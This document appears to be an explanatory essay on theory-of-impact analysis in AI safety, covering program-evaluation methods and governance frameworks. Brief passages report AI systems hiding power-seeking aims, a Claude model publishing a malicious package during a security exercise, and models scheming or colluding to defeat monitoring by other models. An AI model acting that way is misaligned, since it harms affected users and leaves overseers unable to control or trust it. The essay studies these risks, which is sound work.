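# Theory-of-impact analysis in AI safety: judging research by how it would change outcomes

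## What a theory of impact is and why AI safety began to ask for one

A *theory of impact* is an account of the steps by which a piece of research, or any other work, would change an outcome that matters. The term is common in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from artificial intelligence, where the outcome is usually a catastrophe that more advanced systems might cause. Someone who gives a theory of impact says who would use the work, what decision they would make differently because of it, and why that decision would lower the risk.

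An anomaly detector flags inputs or behaviour unlike what a system normally meets. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich showed that training such detectors on a wide range of real outliers makes them much better at catching kinds they have never seen. Most machine learning papers would stop there. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposed that safety researchers also fill in an "X-Risk Sheet" of fifteen questions about a paper ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It included five completed sheets as examples, one of them for the 2019 paper.

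On the sheet for the anomaly paper, the users are the people who operate and oversee AI systems. A good detector gives them a more accurate picture of what a system is doing, so they can step in before a problem spreads. The method also takes few resources, which gives future designers less reason to leave it out, and Hendrycks and Mazeika add elsewhere that regulators might be able to require such tools in a crisis. As a case with many lives at stake, they imagine that weapons of mass harm have become easy to get and that a detector flags suspicious activity before anyone uses them. If the weapons were themselves power-seeking AI systems hiding their aims, detection might be essential to finding them. They also list two drawbacks of their work. A totalitarian government could use anomaly detectors to entrench itself, and a model trained on labelled examples would detect some dangerous behaviour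 better. They judge that the benefits outweigh the first drawback, but they quantify neither.

This is a long chain, and only argument supports its later links. The people who drew it were also evaluating their own paper. Somewhat oddly, none of the fifteen questions is directly about whose decision the work would change, so a reader has to infer that from the answers.

### The vocabulary

People in AI safety often use *theory of impact* and *theory of change* to mean the same thing. Evaluators of aid and social programs, including Carol Weiss, were already using the second term in the 1990s.

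*Existential safety* means preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparably bad outcome, which is close to the AI researcher Andrew Critch's 2020 definition. It covers stopping an AI system from seizing a country's nuclear arsenal, but not stopping a self-driving car from hitting a cyclist, which is AI safety in the everyday sense. *AI alignment* is the narrower aim of getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what a person or institution wants. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme failure of alignment, in which a superintelligent machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the whole solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Critch insisted on separating the two terms because he thought that aligning one system with one person would not be enough to secure existential safety.

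*AI Governance*, by the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2022), defines AI governance as the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, together with the policy and research efforts to make that go well. An example would be a law requiring companies to let outsiders test a model before release.

A *threat model* describes how AI would cause the harm that the work aims to prevent. In the slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, DeepMind researcher Shah divides a threat model into a development model (how people come to build very powerful AI) and a risk model (how that AI then leads to catastrophe). In Shah's example, neural networks trained on many tasks acquire general skills. Then something in the world changes, such as the start of a pandemic, and the AI adapts and stays influential but no longer does what people want. Researchers need the development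 model to judge how likely the danger is and the risk model to tell which remedies would help.

A *lever* is a point at which deliberate action could change the outcome. A company's rule against releasing any model that fails a safety test is a lever, and a researcher who builds a better test makes the rule more effective. *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a literature review, lists the levers available to each important actor separately from the "pathways to influence" through which other people might get that actor to use them. This distinction matters for researchers because they rarely control levers themselves.

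An analyst can build the chain from either end. *Backward chaining* starts from the desired outcome and works back to what must happen first. For example, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked its interviewees to imagine that AI would have caused an existential catastrophe if the AI safety community had not prevented it, and then to explain what the community did. *Forward chaining* starts from what someone can study or build now and works out what it could lead to. Hendrycks and Mazeika did this when they traced the possible uses of a finished paper on outliers.

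Hendrycks and Mazeika were wary of backward chaining, at least in its strict form. Older methods of accident analysis trace a failure through a chain of events to a single "root cause". They argue that large systems rarely fail that way, and that accidents also result from feedback loops, deadline pressure, a poor safety culture and under-resourced safety teams. A reviewer who demands a direct link from each paper to a specific failure will therefore undervalue work on these diffuse causes. Their sheet has one question for direct effects and another for diffuse ones, though the second is easy to satisfy, since almost any competent safety paper could be said to improve safety culture.

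### Why the usual feedback is missing

In most fields, people can check whether their work helps by observing its results. The EA Forum's wiki explains theories of change with an example in which a charity hands out malaria nets, families sleep under them, fewer people fall ill, and lives are saved. (The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) The charity's staff can visit homes to see whether the nets hang over the beds, and compare malaria rates between villages. If the theory is wrong somewhere, they have a good chance of finding out where and can try again.

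Bostrom argued in 2002 that existential risks in general cannot be managed by trial and error. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics, poisonous foods and even world wars by trial and error because these happened many times and left survivors to draw lessons. A permanent catastrophe happens at most once. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that people do plan successfully for a distant and uncertain future, for example by saving for retirement. However, savers can look at how earlier generations of savers fared, while nobody has watched another civilisation build advanced AI.

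The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence that a research program worked. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe over some decade is 10 percent without the program and 5 percent with it, which would be an extraordinary success. The decade would pass safely with probability 0.90 without the program and 0.95 with it, so an observer who sees it pass safely should raise the odds that the program worked by a factor of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who began at 50 percent confidence would end at about 51 percent.

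Judging safety work by observed outcomes gets harder as safety improves. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". If *p* is the probability that nothing goes wrong, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − *p*), so 90 percent reliability is one nine and 99.99 percent is four. Each added nine cuts the chance of failure tenfold, and they argue that when the risk is existential, each one is worth a great deal. But going from two nines to three only raises the chance of a safe outcome from 0.99 to 0.999, a difference we could hardly detect by watching things go well.

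As of late 2026, the lack of this measurement is a problem for policy. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of proposals to slow frontier AI, starts from the observation that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard, meaning the monthly chance of catastrophe. A regulator might want to promise both a cap on that hazard and a limit on how long development falls behind schedule. In Gan's scenario, the hazard from the final and most capable model, left unprotected, would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it roughly 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, with all of a company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes a little over 17 months, within the 30 that the schedule allows. If safety research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months and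 no rule could keep both promises. The assumed productivity comes from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and not from data, so the regulator would have to commit before learning whether it could keep both promises.

Governments have faced a broader form of the same problem. According to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*, the report's experts described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who wait may expose citizens to harm, while those who act without a sound technical understanding may design bad policies.

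Some feedback arrives early. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026), a forum post, describes a security exercise in which an error in the target's setup instructions misled one of Anthropic's Claude models. The model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before automated scanners caught it. Incidents like this test steps in a theory of impact, such as whether monitoring works and whether the company responds. But the record is patchy. The same post cites a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that the leading laboratories consistently publish their models' scores on capability benchmarks but not on most safety benchmarks.

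The early signals could also become unreliable. According to Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), current models show no very significant scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate) or collusion, which lets developers use some models to monitor others. If that changed, even measuring alignment would become hard, since models are already quite good at recognising their own situation. Indirect feedback is therefore probably most useful before the danger that worries many safety researchers appears.

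For all these reasons, people who have to choose between projects now judge them largely by how they expect the work to change outcomes. The lack of feedback is the main reason to write down the chain from work to outcome, but it also means that nobody can fully check the chain. While people can eventually check a theory about malaria nets against malaria figures, a wrong theory about preventing an AI catastrophe may survive for decades if it is persuasive.

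### How the habit spread, 2018 to 2022

People who worried about AI reasoned about strategy long before they spoke of theories of impact. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of AI existential safety, dates the start of more rigorous work to the 2000s, when writers began to apply decision theory and Bayesian reasoning to AI systems. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom already reasoned from a danger to when action would be needed. He argued that destructive self-replicating nanomachines looked easier to build than a defence against them, and inferred that there would probably be a period of vulnerability in which the technology had to be kept out of the wrong hands. But he organized the paper by kind of disaster, in rough order of probability, and he wanted to learn where effort should go in general.

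The later documents applied the question to individual lines of research and recorded the answers. Dafoe's *AI governance* (2018) set out a research agenda for the new field of governance. In September 2020, Dafoe argued in *AI Governance*, an essay with "theory of impact" in its subtitle, that research matters through the later decisions it helps other people make. Critch's overview, from November of that year, scored ten existing research areas for their helpfulness to existential safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika's sheets followed in June 2022. On 1 November 2022, members of DeepMind's safety team posted *Clarifying AI X-risk*, a review of threat models undertaken partly to generate and prioritise research projects.

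The change was modest in that good researchers had presumably always had some idea of why their work mattered. But writing that idea down for every field, including fields whose value people had taken for granted, made it possible to compare fields and to criticize a single step in the reasoning. For example, a critic of the anomaly detection sheet can accept that detectors will improve but deny that regulators would ever require them. The critic could not disagree so specifically with a general feeling that anomaly detection is "relevant to safety".

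After 2022 the question came up in more ordinary settings. Google DeepMind (2023) published a diagram in which tests for dangerous capabilities and for alignment feed into a risk assessment, which then feeds into governance processes. At a workshop for AI researchers in the summer of 2023, attendees interested in the internal workings of models discussed which stories of impact excited them, what success would look like and how each might fail. The organiser, who wrote up the exercise as *Impact stories for model internals*, was surprised by how diverse their motives were. In 2024 the *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewers asked which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most, what its theory of change was, and whether it could backfire.

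These documents show that some prominent people asked for theories of impact and that others answered. They are much weaker evidence of how many researchers used such theories to choose their projects. Someone may write a theory of impact and pick different work because of it, or write one to justify a choice already made, and the text can look the same in both cases.

It remains unsettled how to build a chain whose steps are specific enough to be wrong. It is also unclear whether the exercise changed what people worked on, and in particular whether it moved them from technical research towards governance or they were moving anyway. Critics also suspect that it favours work that is easy to explain. The governance theories of 2018 to 2021 predicted whose expertise would count and which mechanisms companies and governments would adopt, and readers can now compare those predictions with what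 had happened by December 2026.

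## Drawing the chain from work to outcome

The usual procedure for drawing such a chain comes from people who evaluated anti-poverty programs in the United States. Around 1990, private foundations began paying for "comprehensive community initiatives", which tackled health care, schools, jobs and housing in one poor neighbourhood at once. Evaluators had no good way to measure what these initiatives achieved, because they could not randomly assign whole neighbourhoods to a treatment group, and a neighbourhood's crime or unemployment figures change for many reasons unrelated to the grant. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, Carol Weiss (1995) suggested that evaluators write down in fine detail how the people behind a program expect it to work, then collect data on the steps to find where those expectations fail.

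### From a training course to a steady job

Weiss's simplest example is a job-training program for disadvantaged young people. The staff teach job skills and also work habits, such as arriving on time and getting along with a supervisor. The sponsors hope that trainees will end up in steady work. Weiss listed fifteen things that have to happen for the program to succeed:

1. The program offers training for attractive occupations, in places young people can reach.
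2. News of the training reaches them.
3. They sign up.
4. They attend regularly.
5. Those who need a stipend or child care get it.
6. Trainers teach well, and teach marketable skills.
7. Trainers turn up regularly and give helpful advice.
8. Trainees learn the lessons about work habits and skills.
9. They take the values to heart and absorb the knowledge.
10. They look for jobs.
11. Jobs with adequate pay exist in the fields they trained for.
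12. Employers hire them.
13. They perform well.
14. Employers support them.
15. They stay, and become regular workers with good earnings.

Several of these steps often fail. Young people are hard to recruit, and many of those who enrol drop out or attend erratically. The teaching may be poor. Sometimes the promised jobs never appear, because the skills do not match the market or employers will not take the trainees. Many who do get jobs soon leave them. Weiss thought this explained why such programs usually achieve so little. In the best cases, participants' employment rate is perhaps 5 to 10 percent higher than non-participants'. Policymakers hailed a welfare-to-work program in San Diego as a great success because about 6 percent more of its participants than of a control group had jobs after two years. A five-year follow-up found that some of the difference had faded.

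The sponsors could also be wrong that young people lack jobs because they lack skills and habits. The area may have few entry-level jobs with prospects, the trainees may have no transport, or illegal work may pay more for less effort. Excellent training would then change little, just as good safety research might change little if it addressed the wrong threat model.

### Working backward

The procedure that developed from this work has five steps: fix the final outcome, map backward from it, write down the assumption behind each link, mark the weakest links, and choose signs that would show that a link is failing.

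James Connell and Anne Kubisch, in *Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives*, built on Weiss's proposal and thought the order of the steps important. Planners begin with the long-term outcome and ask what must be in place just before it. They continue back through intermediate and early outcomes until they reach activities they could start now. They work out what resources they need last, and if they cannot raise enough, they scale down the outcomes and then the activities. An analyst who started from the goal of young people in steady work might conclude that a bus route would keep more of them there than a course would, an option that someone who started from the course would probably never consider.

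The middle of the chain is the hardest part. Connell and Kubisch found that people easily agree on distant goals, since hardly anyone opposes better graduation rates, and easily list their first activities. They struggle to say what should happen in between, partly because little evidence connects early results to later ones. When evaluators asked what an initiative would be doing in its fifth year, a common answer was to ask again in the fourth. Intermediate outcomes are also more contentious, because someone stands to lose from them. Reforming local schools may require moving funds, rewriting job descriptions and perhaps laying people off, and education professionals who endorsed better results for all children may object to that.

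Writing down assumptions can be uncomfortable. Weiss read the planning documents of the community initiatives and found an apparent assumption that about half a million dollars a year would make a significant difference to a neighbourhood, although the War on Poverty of the 1960s had spent far more. Another was that city agencies would give up some of their authority to coordinate their services, although every study Weiss knew of had found such coordination extraordinarily difficult. The sponsors may have had answers to both points, but nobody could ask for them until the assumptions were written down.

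Planners can then check each link against existing evidence and mark the most doubtful ones. Connell and Kubisch did this for a hypothetical school reform. Research gave good reason to think that certain changes at a school would help its students, but there was much less reason to think that a neighbourhood task force could get the school to make them. An evaluator should therefore watch the task force most closely. Some links need no attention. Evaluators of programs that help smokers quit count how many people quit but do not measure their health afterward, because earlier research has established that quitting reduces illness and death.

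The last step is to decide in advance what failure would look like. For the training program, the signs might be that fewer than half the trainees still attend after a month, or that graduates find work only in trades they did not study. Weiss warned that loosely worded theories fit almost any data, and advised people to state what they are *not* assuming as well as what they are. She also distrusted neighbourhood-wide statistics as evidence, because they include many people the program never reached and nobody knows how long an effect should take to appear in them.

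A program may also work in several ways at once. A counsellor might help a young woman by giving her insight into her situation, serving as a role model, telling her about jobs or referring her elsewhere. Weiss recommended following all of these routes and dropping one only when the evidence showed that its effects had petered out.

### Logic models and theories of change

Many organisations stop at a *logic model*, a row of boxes for inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impacts, with arrows between them. For the training program, the boxes might contain staff and money, the course, the number of graduates, the number in work and a fall in poverty. Patricia Rogers (2007), in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, thought such diagrams could be a very good start, especially for organisations used to thinking about their activities rather than their results. But the arrows have no labels, so the diagram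 leaves out why graduates should find work, which a theory of change has to explain.

Rogers cited the example of security cameras in car parks, which might reduce theft because police use them to catch thieves and take them off the streets, or because thieves notice them and stay away. A logic model would look the same in both cases, but a city copying the scheme would need to know whether to pay for people to watch the screens or for more visible cameras.

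Researchers' plans often leave out why one step would lead to the next, as in "We publish a method, and companies adopt it." The plan becomes a theory once someone adds reasons, for example that the method makes testing cheaper and that engineers can use it without retraining their models. Critics can then check whether each claim is true.

Usage is not consistent. In a 1997 chapter that appears alongside Rogers's article, Weiss treated logic models and program theories as much the same thing, provided that "theory" means only the professional reasoning behind a program. The same chapter separates *implementation theory*, which covers whether staff carry out the program as planned, from *programmatic theory*, which covers how participants respond and why that leads to the outcome. Evaluators often tested only implementation theory. For example, one team studied a school program meant to protect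 children's hearts by changing how they thought about food. The team measured how much of the course teachers completed and how far they altered it, and related this to what the children knew and what they intended to eat. It did not report whether the psychological changes meant to drive the children's behaviour had occurred.

Connell and Kubisch proposed three tests of a good theory of change. It is *plausible* if evidence and common sense suggest the activities would lead to the outcomes. It is *doable* if the necessary money, people, technology, institutions and political support will be available. It is *testable* if it is specific and complete enough for an evaluator to track its progress credibly.

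Plausibility is probably the easiest of these to satisfy and the least informative, because it depends so much on who is judging. Connell and Kubisch imagined a neighbourhood that wants less crime. Law enforcement would propose more police, while urban planners would want to improve open spaces or tear down abandoned houses. Family therapists would support adolescents from violent homes, and residents might name the drug dealers. Connell and Kubisch advised whoever is planning the effort to draw on all of these groups.

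They also wanted everyone involved to agree beforehand on what would count as success. If the activities, the surrounding conditions and the outcomes turned out roughly as expected, the parties would credit the initiative. They acknowledged this was weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. The standard seems to us suited to convincing people who already accept the theory, and an outsider could reasonably ask for more.

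### What evaluators found when they checked

In *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice* (2000), Johanna Birckmayer and Carol Weiss examined six published evaluations that had set out to follow a program's theory. None of the original theories was completely right.

Six evaluations is a small sample, and a theory with a dozen steps can easily be wrong about one of them and still be useful. The evaluators also learned things that a simple comparison of results would probably have missed. In at least one case each, they identified unnecessary parts of a program, found intermediate changes between the activity and the outcome, and showed how hard it was to expand a successful pilot. Birckmayer and Weiss also said the approach gave evaluations clarity and focus, though they noted that the evaluators did not always explain how their data bore on the theory.

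One study that Weiss described in 1997 shows that a failure can be useful. A program tried to prevent teenage drug use by involving parents, who would then monitor their children's friendships. Parents were hard to engage, and those who came did not believe that their children's friends used drugs, so they saw nothing to monitor. Measuring only teenage drug use would have shown that the program had disappointed, but not that the parents' beliefs were the obstacle.

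The method did not reliably produce good theories. Weiss complained in 1997 that many were simplistic, partial or plainly wrong, because evaluators relied on whatever assumptions they could get from the program's staff. Ten years later, Rogers still found health campaigns that rested entirely on the discredited idea that better knowledge changes attitudes and therefore behaviour. Rogers also quoted a harsher critic, Daniel Stufflebeam, who thought theory-based evaluation was usually not feasible to do properly and that botched attempts could be counterproductive. Rogers disagreed, and thought evaluators could improve a theory by comparing rival explanations, using existing research and asking the people a program served how they thought it worked.

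### How effective altruists took it up

The programmer and activist Aaron Swartz took the phrase "theory of change" from the nonprofit world and applied it to politics. In *A Theory of Change* (2008), he complained that most campaign groups know their first steps (write to a newspaper) and their last ones (stop global warming) but seem to expect a miracle in between. In *Theory of Change* (March 2010), he said he was increasingly convinced that skill at developing such theories separates effective people from ineffective ones.

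Swartz's example was cutting the US defence budget. A blogger who wants this will usually write a blog post. Swartz called this following a "theory of action", which is another name for forward chaining. A campaigner who works backward starts with what would shrink the budget, which is Congress voting for a smaller one and the president signing it. Politicians vote that way if they think it is right, if it helps them win re-election or if their peers press them. A stranger who stops them in a hallway won't persuade them, so the campaigner has to find out whom they trust and how to persuade those people. Someone must also draft a measure and get it introduced. Swartz admitted that it could take a long time to reach a step the campaigner could take.

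Mapping all the way back may also lead nowhere. A reader, Seth Finkelstein, replied that it can reveal that nobody knows how to achieve the goal, or that trying is very risky. That seems right, although it would be useful to learn this before spending years on a campaign. A commenter on a later LessWrong post, *Why a theory of change is better than a theory of action*, pointed out that WikiLeaks had a theory of change without any multi-step plan. It identified one mechanism that it believed would bring change and acted on it.

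Swartz's remark is still in use. Jona Glade (2025) included it in *Focusing on what matters*, workshop slides on planning for nonprofits, next to advice from Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities.

In 2019, Charity Entrepreneurship applied the idea to research in a guide called *Are you working on a research agenda?* Researchers using its method list the people whose decisions their work could inform and weight each by the resources they control and the odds of influencing them. They ask these people which questions would help, have them rate every candidate question, and choose from the highest-scoring ones. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests spending at least 10 percent of total time on designing the agenda. One commenter, who had looked into evidence-based policy, thought researchers generally put too much weight on what decision-makers ask for, since much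 foundational research has indirect effects. This objection matters a good deal for AI safety because the most important decision-makers may not yet hold their jobs.

In Charity Entrepreneurship's fuller guidance, *Nailing the basics* (July 2023), Aidan Alexander favoured working backward to guard against confirmation bias, so that the planner asks which activity the evidence supports instead of looking for evidence to support a favourite activity. Each step should also name who acts. "Parents bring children to immunisation camps" is better than "children are brought to immunisation camps" because it prompts the planner to ask why parents might stay at home.

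Alexander listed four common mistakes:

- Stopping before the outcome that matters. A charity that aims only at more immunisations may choose a district with good clinics over one with more disease.
- Leaving out detail, either by leaping from "publish research" to "lives are saved" or by merging separate events. A government can introduce a regulation and never enforce it.
- Drawing the diagram once and never looking at it again.
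- Failing to use it to decide what to measure.

The guidance included an example of a bad theory for a research organisation: review the literature, find insights that seem useful, and publish them. Even the better version that Alexander showed, from a real charity, left out steps between communicating the research and organisations changing what they do. The organisations would first have to understand, value and use the evidence. Alexander wanted foundations to expect a theory of change from every applicant, much as some AI safety funders now do in their grant forms.

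### The 2020 argument about diagrams

In July 2020, Michael Aird asked on the EA Forum, *Do research organisations make theory of change diagrams?* Aird knew of only two that had published one. They were the Happier Lives Institute, which studies measures of well-being, and Convergence Analysis, where Aird had worked until recently and had helped make the diagram. Convergence had left out the arrows between particular activities and outcomes, partly because so many arrows would have cluttered the page. By December, Aird's count had risen to six. Aird had not searched systematically, and organisations may have kept other diagrams private.

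Max Daniel replied that nearly all organisations should plan their strategy explicitly and usually publish the plan. Daniel thought most of the benefit comes from the thinking that leaders have to do, rather than from the plan itself, and that publication gives them a reason to think carefully. Daniel had seen managers try to evaluate a program years after it began and find that nobody had recorded how participants were doing at the start. Others had designed a program for people like themselves and noticed only months later that some of the audience was different.

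Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute said making the diagram was "quite a painful process" but very useful. Plant thought that without it, the plan would have been less thoughtful and each team member would have had a different one in mind. After drawing it, the institute surveyed people it hoped to influence about their concerns with well-being measures, and based its research agenda on their answers. This is the best evidence in the discussion that the exercise changed what someone studied, although it comes from the person who ran it.

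Lukas Gloor, drawing on experience at a small research organisation in a young field, was sceptical of formal documents that set out paths to impact. He argued that good prioritisation is mostly a mindset, and that an organisation should hire researchers who already think through those paths every day. Such people would find it tedious to write down what is second nature to them, and the result would be too simple to be useful. Gloor preferred to have one person write up what could be improved and then let the core staff discuss the least obvious questions. He granted that formal documents might help organisations that were larger or whose staff disagreed about the mission.

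Gloor also wanted strategy discussions and written conclusions, so the two sides differed mainly over whether talented people will notice questions that don't come up in their daily work. Daniel thought they often would not, and that a planning process works as a checklist for such questions. Gloor's experience somewhat supports Daniel's view. He had written an internal document scoring possible goals, such as money or societal influence, by how useful each would be if different interventions turned out to matter most. The document clarified his objections to the organisation's strategy. Little changed at first, but major changes in 2017 strongly reflected the document's conclusions.

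Other contributors worried that writing a theory down could cause problems. In a comment that Aird copied into the thread, Owen Cotton-Barratt observed that a person's best explicit statement of a plan can be "dumber" than the internal sense that guides them, in which case sharing it may mislead people. Matt Lerner had worked with a large American foundation that expressed everything in logic models. The models helped busy staff understand proposals quickly, but some reports had pages of tiny boxes that few people would ever read. Lerner suggested a limit of about twenty boxes. Aird's list of drawbacks included the risk of neglecting worthwhile work that did not fit the map.

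All of this is testimony. Nobody in the thread had compared organisations that made diagrams with similar ones that did not.

### From testing theories to choosing work

Aird also asked whether Charity Entrepreneurship would recommend the same approach for research on the long-term future. Its representative, Joey, replied only "Yes". That answer is defensible, but the method is much less useful for AI risk than for social programs.

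Weiss wanted people to write theories down so that evaluators could test them against data, and in the 1997 chapter she described wiser planning as one of the "side benefits". AI safety researchers mostly use theories of impact to decide what work to do, so they rely on the side benefit and usually don't test the theories. Birckmayer and Weiss could report that no original theory was completely right because evaluators had collected data on all six programs. Theories about preventing an AI catastrophe probably contain at least as many errors.

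AI safety also lacks established links between intermediate results and final outcomes. Quitting smoking is accepted as a proxy for better health, but a safety researcher who shows that three companies have adopted a new monitoring tool can't treat adoption as a proxy for a lower risk of catastrophe, because nobody has measured the effect. Aird made a similar point about Convergence, which aimed to improve the long-term future. It was "practically impossible" to assess directly whether it had done so, and very difficult, though less so, to assess its progress along the way.

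A research group can still test the early links, often with few resources, before it commits itself. Glade gives the example of the Fish Welfare Initiative, a charity that tests individual links in its theory on a small scale and expands only after those tests succeed. A safety team could do the same by giving an early version of a tool to one company, then asking whether its engineers ran it before a release and whether the results changed what they did.

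## Choosing the danger and the decisions to influence

The planners of Weiss's job-training program knew what outcome they wanted, but anyone who works backward from an AI catastrophe first has to choose which one, and people who worry about AI disagree about that. Dafoe's 2020 essay is a useful model because he made this choice openly, showed how it changes where effort should go, and then asked how research could help. He then directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and he wrote mainly for longtermists, who think protecting the far future is among the most important things people can do now.

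### Three pictures of advanced AI

Many longtermists came to the subject through what Dafoe calls the *superintelligence perspective*. They imagine an AI agent far more capable than any person, perhaps after rapid self-improvement, and mainly fear that people will lose control of it. A winner-take-all race between developers would make this more likely by giving each a reason to cut corners on safety. Even a developer who built a controllable system would have to decide who controls it and who shares in its benefits.

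People who take the *AI ecology perspective* expect many different systems spread around the world, some like agents and others like services or companies. One of Dafoe's examples is economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which machine agents gradually displace humans from the economy, with no single moment when a superintelligence takes over.

The third perspective treats AI as a *general-purpose technology*, like steam power or electricity. On this view, fairly ordinary AI could do great harm by making surveillance cheaper, concentrating markets in a few companies or shifting military power. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe argued that the AI of that time could create extreme risks if people simply added data, sensors and computing power.

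These perspectives are compatible, since someone who mainly fears superintelligence still needs to understand the economy and the international rivalries in which it would appear. By 2022 Dafoe had rearranged the scheme to treat AI as a general-purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology. The original division is therefore best seen as a provisional tool.

### Misuse, accident and structure

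The essay also relies on a distinction between kinds of cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that analysts usually sorted AI risks into *misuse*, such as faking a video to disrupt an election, and *accidents*, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, and to one person who could have been better motivated or more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to also consider *structural* causes, the ways a technology changes the situation in which everyone acts. On one account of the First World War, which historians still debate, interlocking railway timetables pushed European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

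Their clearest AI example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that if it was oversensitive, the car would look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. An analyst who saw only a technical accident might have recommended better vision software, which would not have prevented this death. Looking at the incentives would lead the analyst to also consider liability law, or a regulator who could require the brake.

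Competitive pressure can lead even rational people to run enormous risks. In 2022, Dafoe illustrated this with a game in which two countries bid up the risk they will accept until one gives way. The game is equivalent to an auction in which both bidders pay. In the simplest textbook version, a player's value for the prize, *v*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the best bid is *v*²/2. The average bid is then 1/6, a third of the average value of 1/2. Dafoe applied this to a leader who would gain as much from winning an AI race as they would lose from nuclear war, and concluded that such a leader should be willing to accept up to a 33 percent chance of nuclear war. He thought real leaders might do worse, since they would be new to the game and might care about honour. If one leader became more cautious, the other might become bolder, so the total risk would usually fall by less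 than expected. An agreement that binds both sides could avoid this problem.

It makes more sense to ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures, than to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, advised against asking about the share because structure is a way of looking at any risk and the categories overlap. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident and also had structural causes.

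The word can also make people seem less responsible than they are. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah noted that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Uber's engineers had knowingly disabled a brake. Someone writing a theory of impact should probably spend little time on the label and name everyone whose decision could have prevented the harm.

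### From a few laboratories to many institutions

If the danger is a single superintelligent agent that could appear soon and improve quickly, the outcome depends almost entirely on the few groups likely to build it. Dafoe concluded that someone who believes this should focus on technical safety research and on helping those groups develop a good culture, sound organisation and safety expertise.

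If many interacting systems shape the outcome, a good culture at one laboratory will achieve less. The relevant decisions would probably also include those of companies that deploy the systems, bodies that set technical standards, and regulators of the markets where the systems compete.

From the general-purpose-technology perspective, the people whose decisions matter include some who may never deal with an AI laboratory. Nuclear powers keep missile submarines at sea because an enemy who cannot find them cannot prevent retaliation. Better undersea sensors and AI analysis of their data might reveal where the submarines are. In a crisis, each side would then have a reason to strike first, even if it only wanted to defend itself. This could happen without any mistake by an AI company or any AI system taking part in the war. The people best placed to reduce this risk are in defence ministries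 and arms-control delegations, and researchers who want to help them must understand nuclear deterrence.

Dafoe called such indirect dangers *risk factors*, borrowing the term from the philosopher Toby Ord. They can matter as much as the immediate cause of a catastrophe, just as policies to reduce smoking can do more against cancer than spending on chemotherapy.

Two people can therefore agree on the size of the risk and disagree about where to work. Suppose both put it at 10 percent. One thinks 9 of those 10 points depend on decisions at the leading laboratories, while the other sees twenty separate routes to catastrophe that each add half a point. Halving the danger at the laboratories would remove 4.5 points by the first person's estimate, while halving the danger from any one route would remove only a quarter of a point by the second person's. The second person has good reason to look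 for measures that reduce the danger from many routes at once, such as training advisers who can move between problems.

Dafoe gave weight to all three perspectives and recommended a diverse portfolio of work, with close links to computer science, social science and policymaking. He admitted that a diverse portfolio makes it harder to set priorities, because someone who takes many topics seriously has to keep comparing them. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he suggested matching people to problems that suit them instead of sending everyone to the single most important one. That is sensible while nobody knows which problem is most important, but it gives up some of the discipline that a theory of impact is supposed to provide, since most social scientists could find a perspective from which their existing work matters.

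### Research as a supply of assets

After choosing a danger, an analyst has to explain how research could reduce it. In Dafoe's *asset-decision model*, research produces assets that people later use to make important decisions. These people might be AI researchers, activists, company heads, generals or diplomats. Assets include technical solutions, a shared understanding of a risk, and a competent adviser whom a minister trusts.

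Under the narrow *product model*, research is valuable mainly for its written answers to specific questions. Research on COVID-19 vaccines fits this model reasonably well because people knew what they needed and could use a working vaccine no matter who developed it. Dafoe thought the model was popular partly because researchers have to give funders a concrete account of what they will produce, and because their careers depend heavily on publications.

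He believed that it greatly undervalues governance research, and estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the value of such research lies outside the written product. For technical AI safety, he gave the product a larger share, but still less than half. He named five other assets:

- expertise from more disciplines, applied to AI governance;
- greater competence among researchers, which they gain by doing the work;
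- intellectual authority for people with thoughtful views on long-term risks;
- a larger field, with wider networks, better career paths and more room for junior people;
- the selection, training, accreditation and placement of junior researchers.

Dafoe called this broader view the *field-building model*. He gave no calculation for the 80 percent, so the figure is an informed guess, and he had an interest in the answer because he ran a centre that was trying to build the field.

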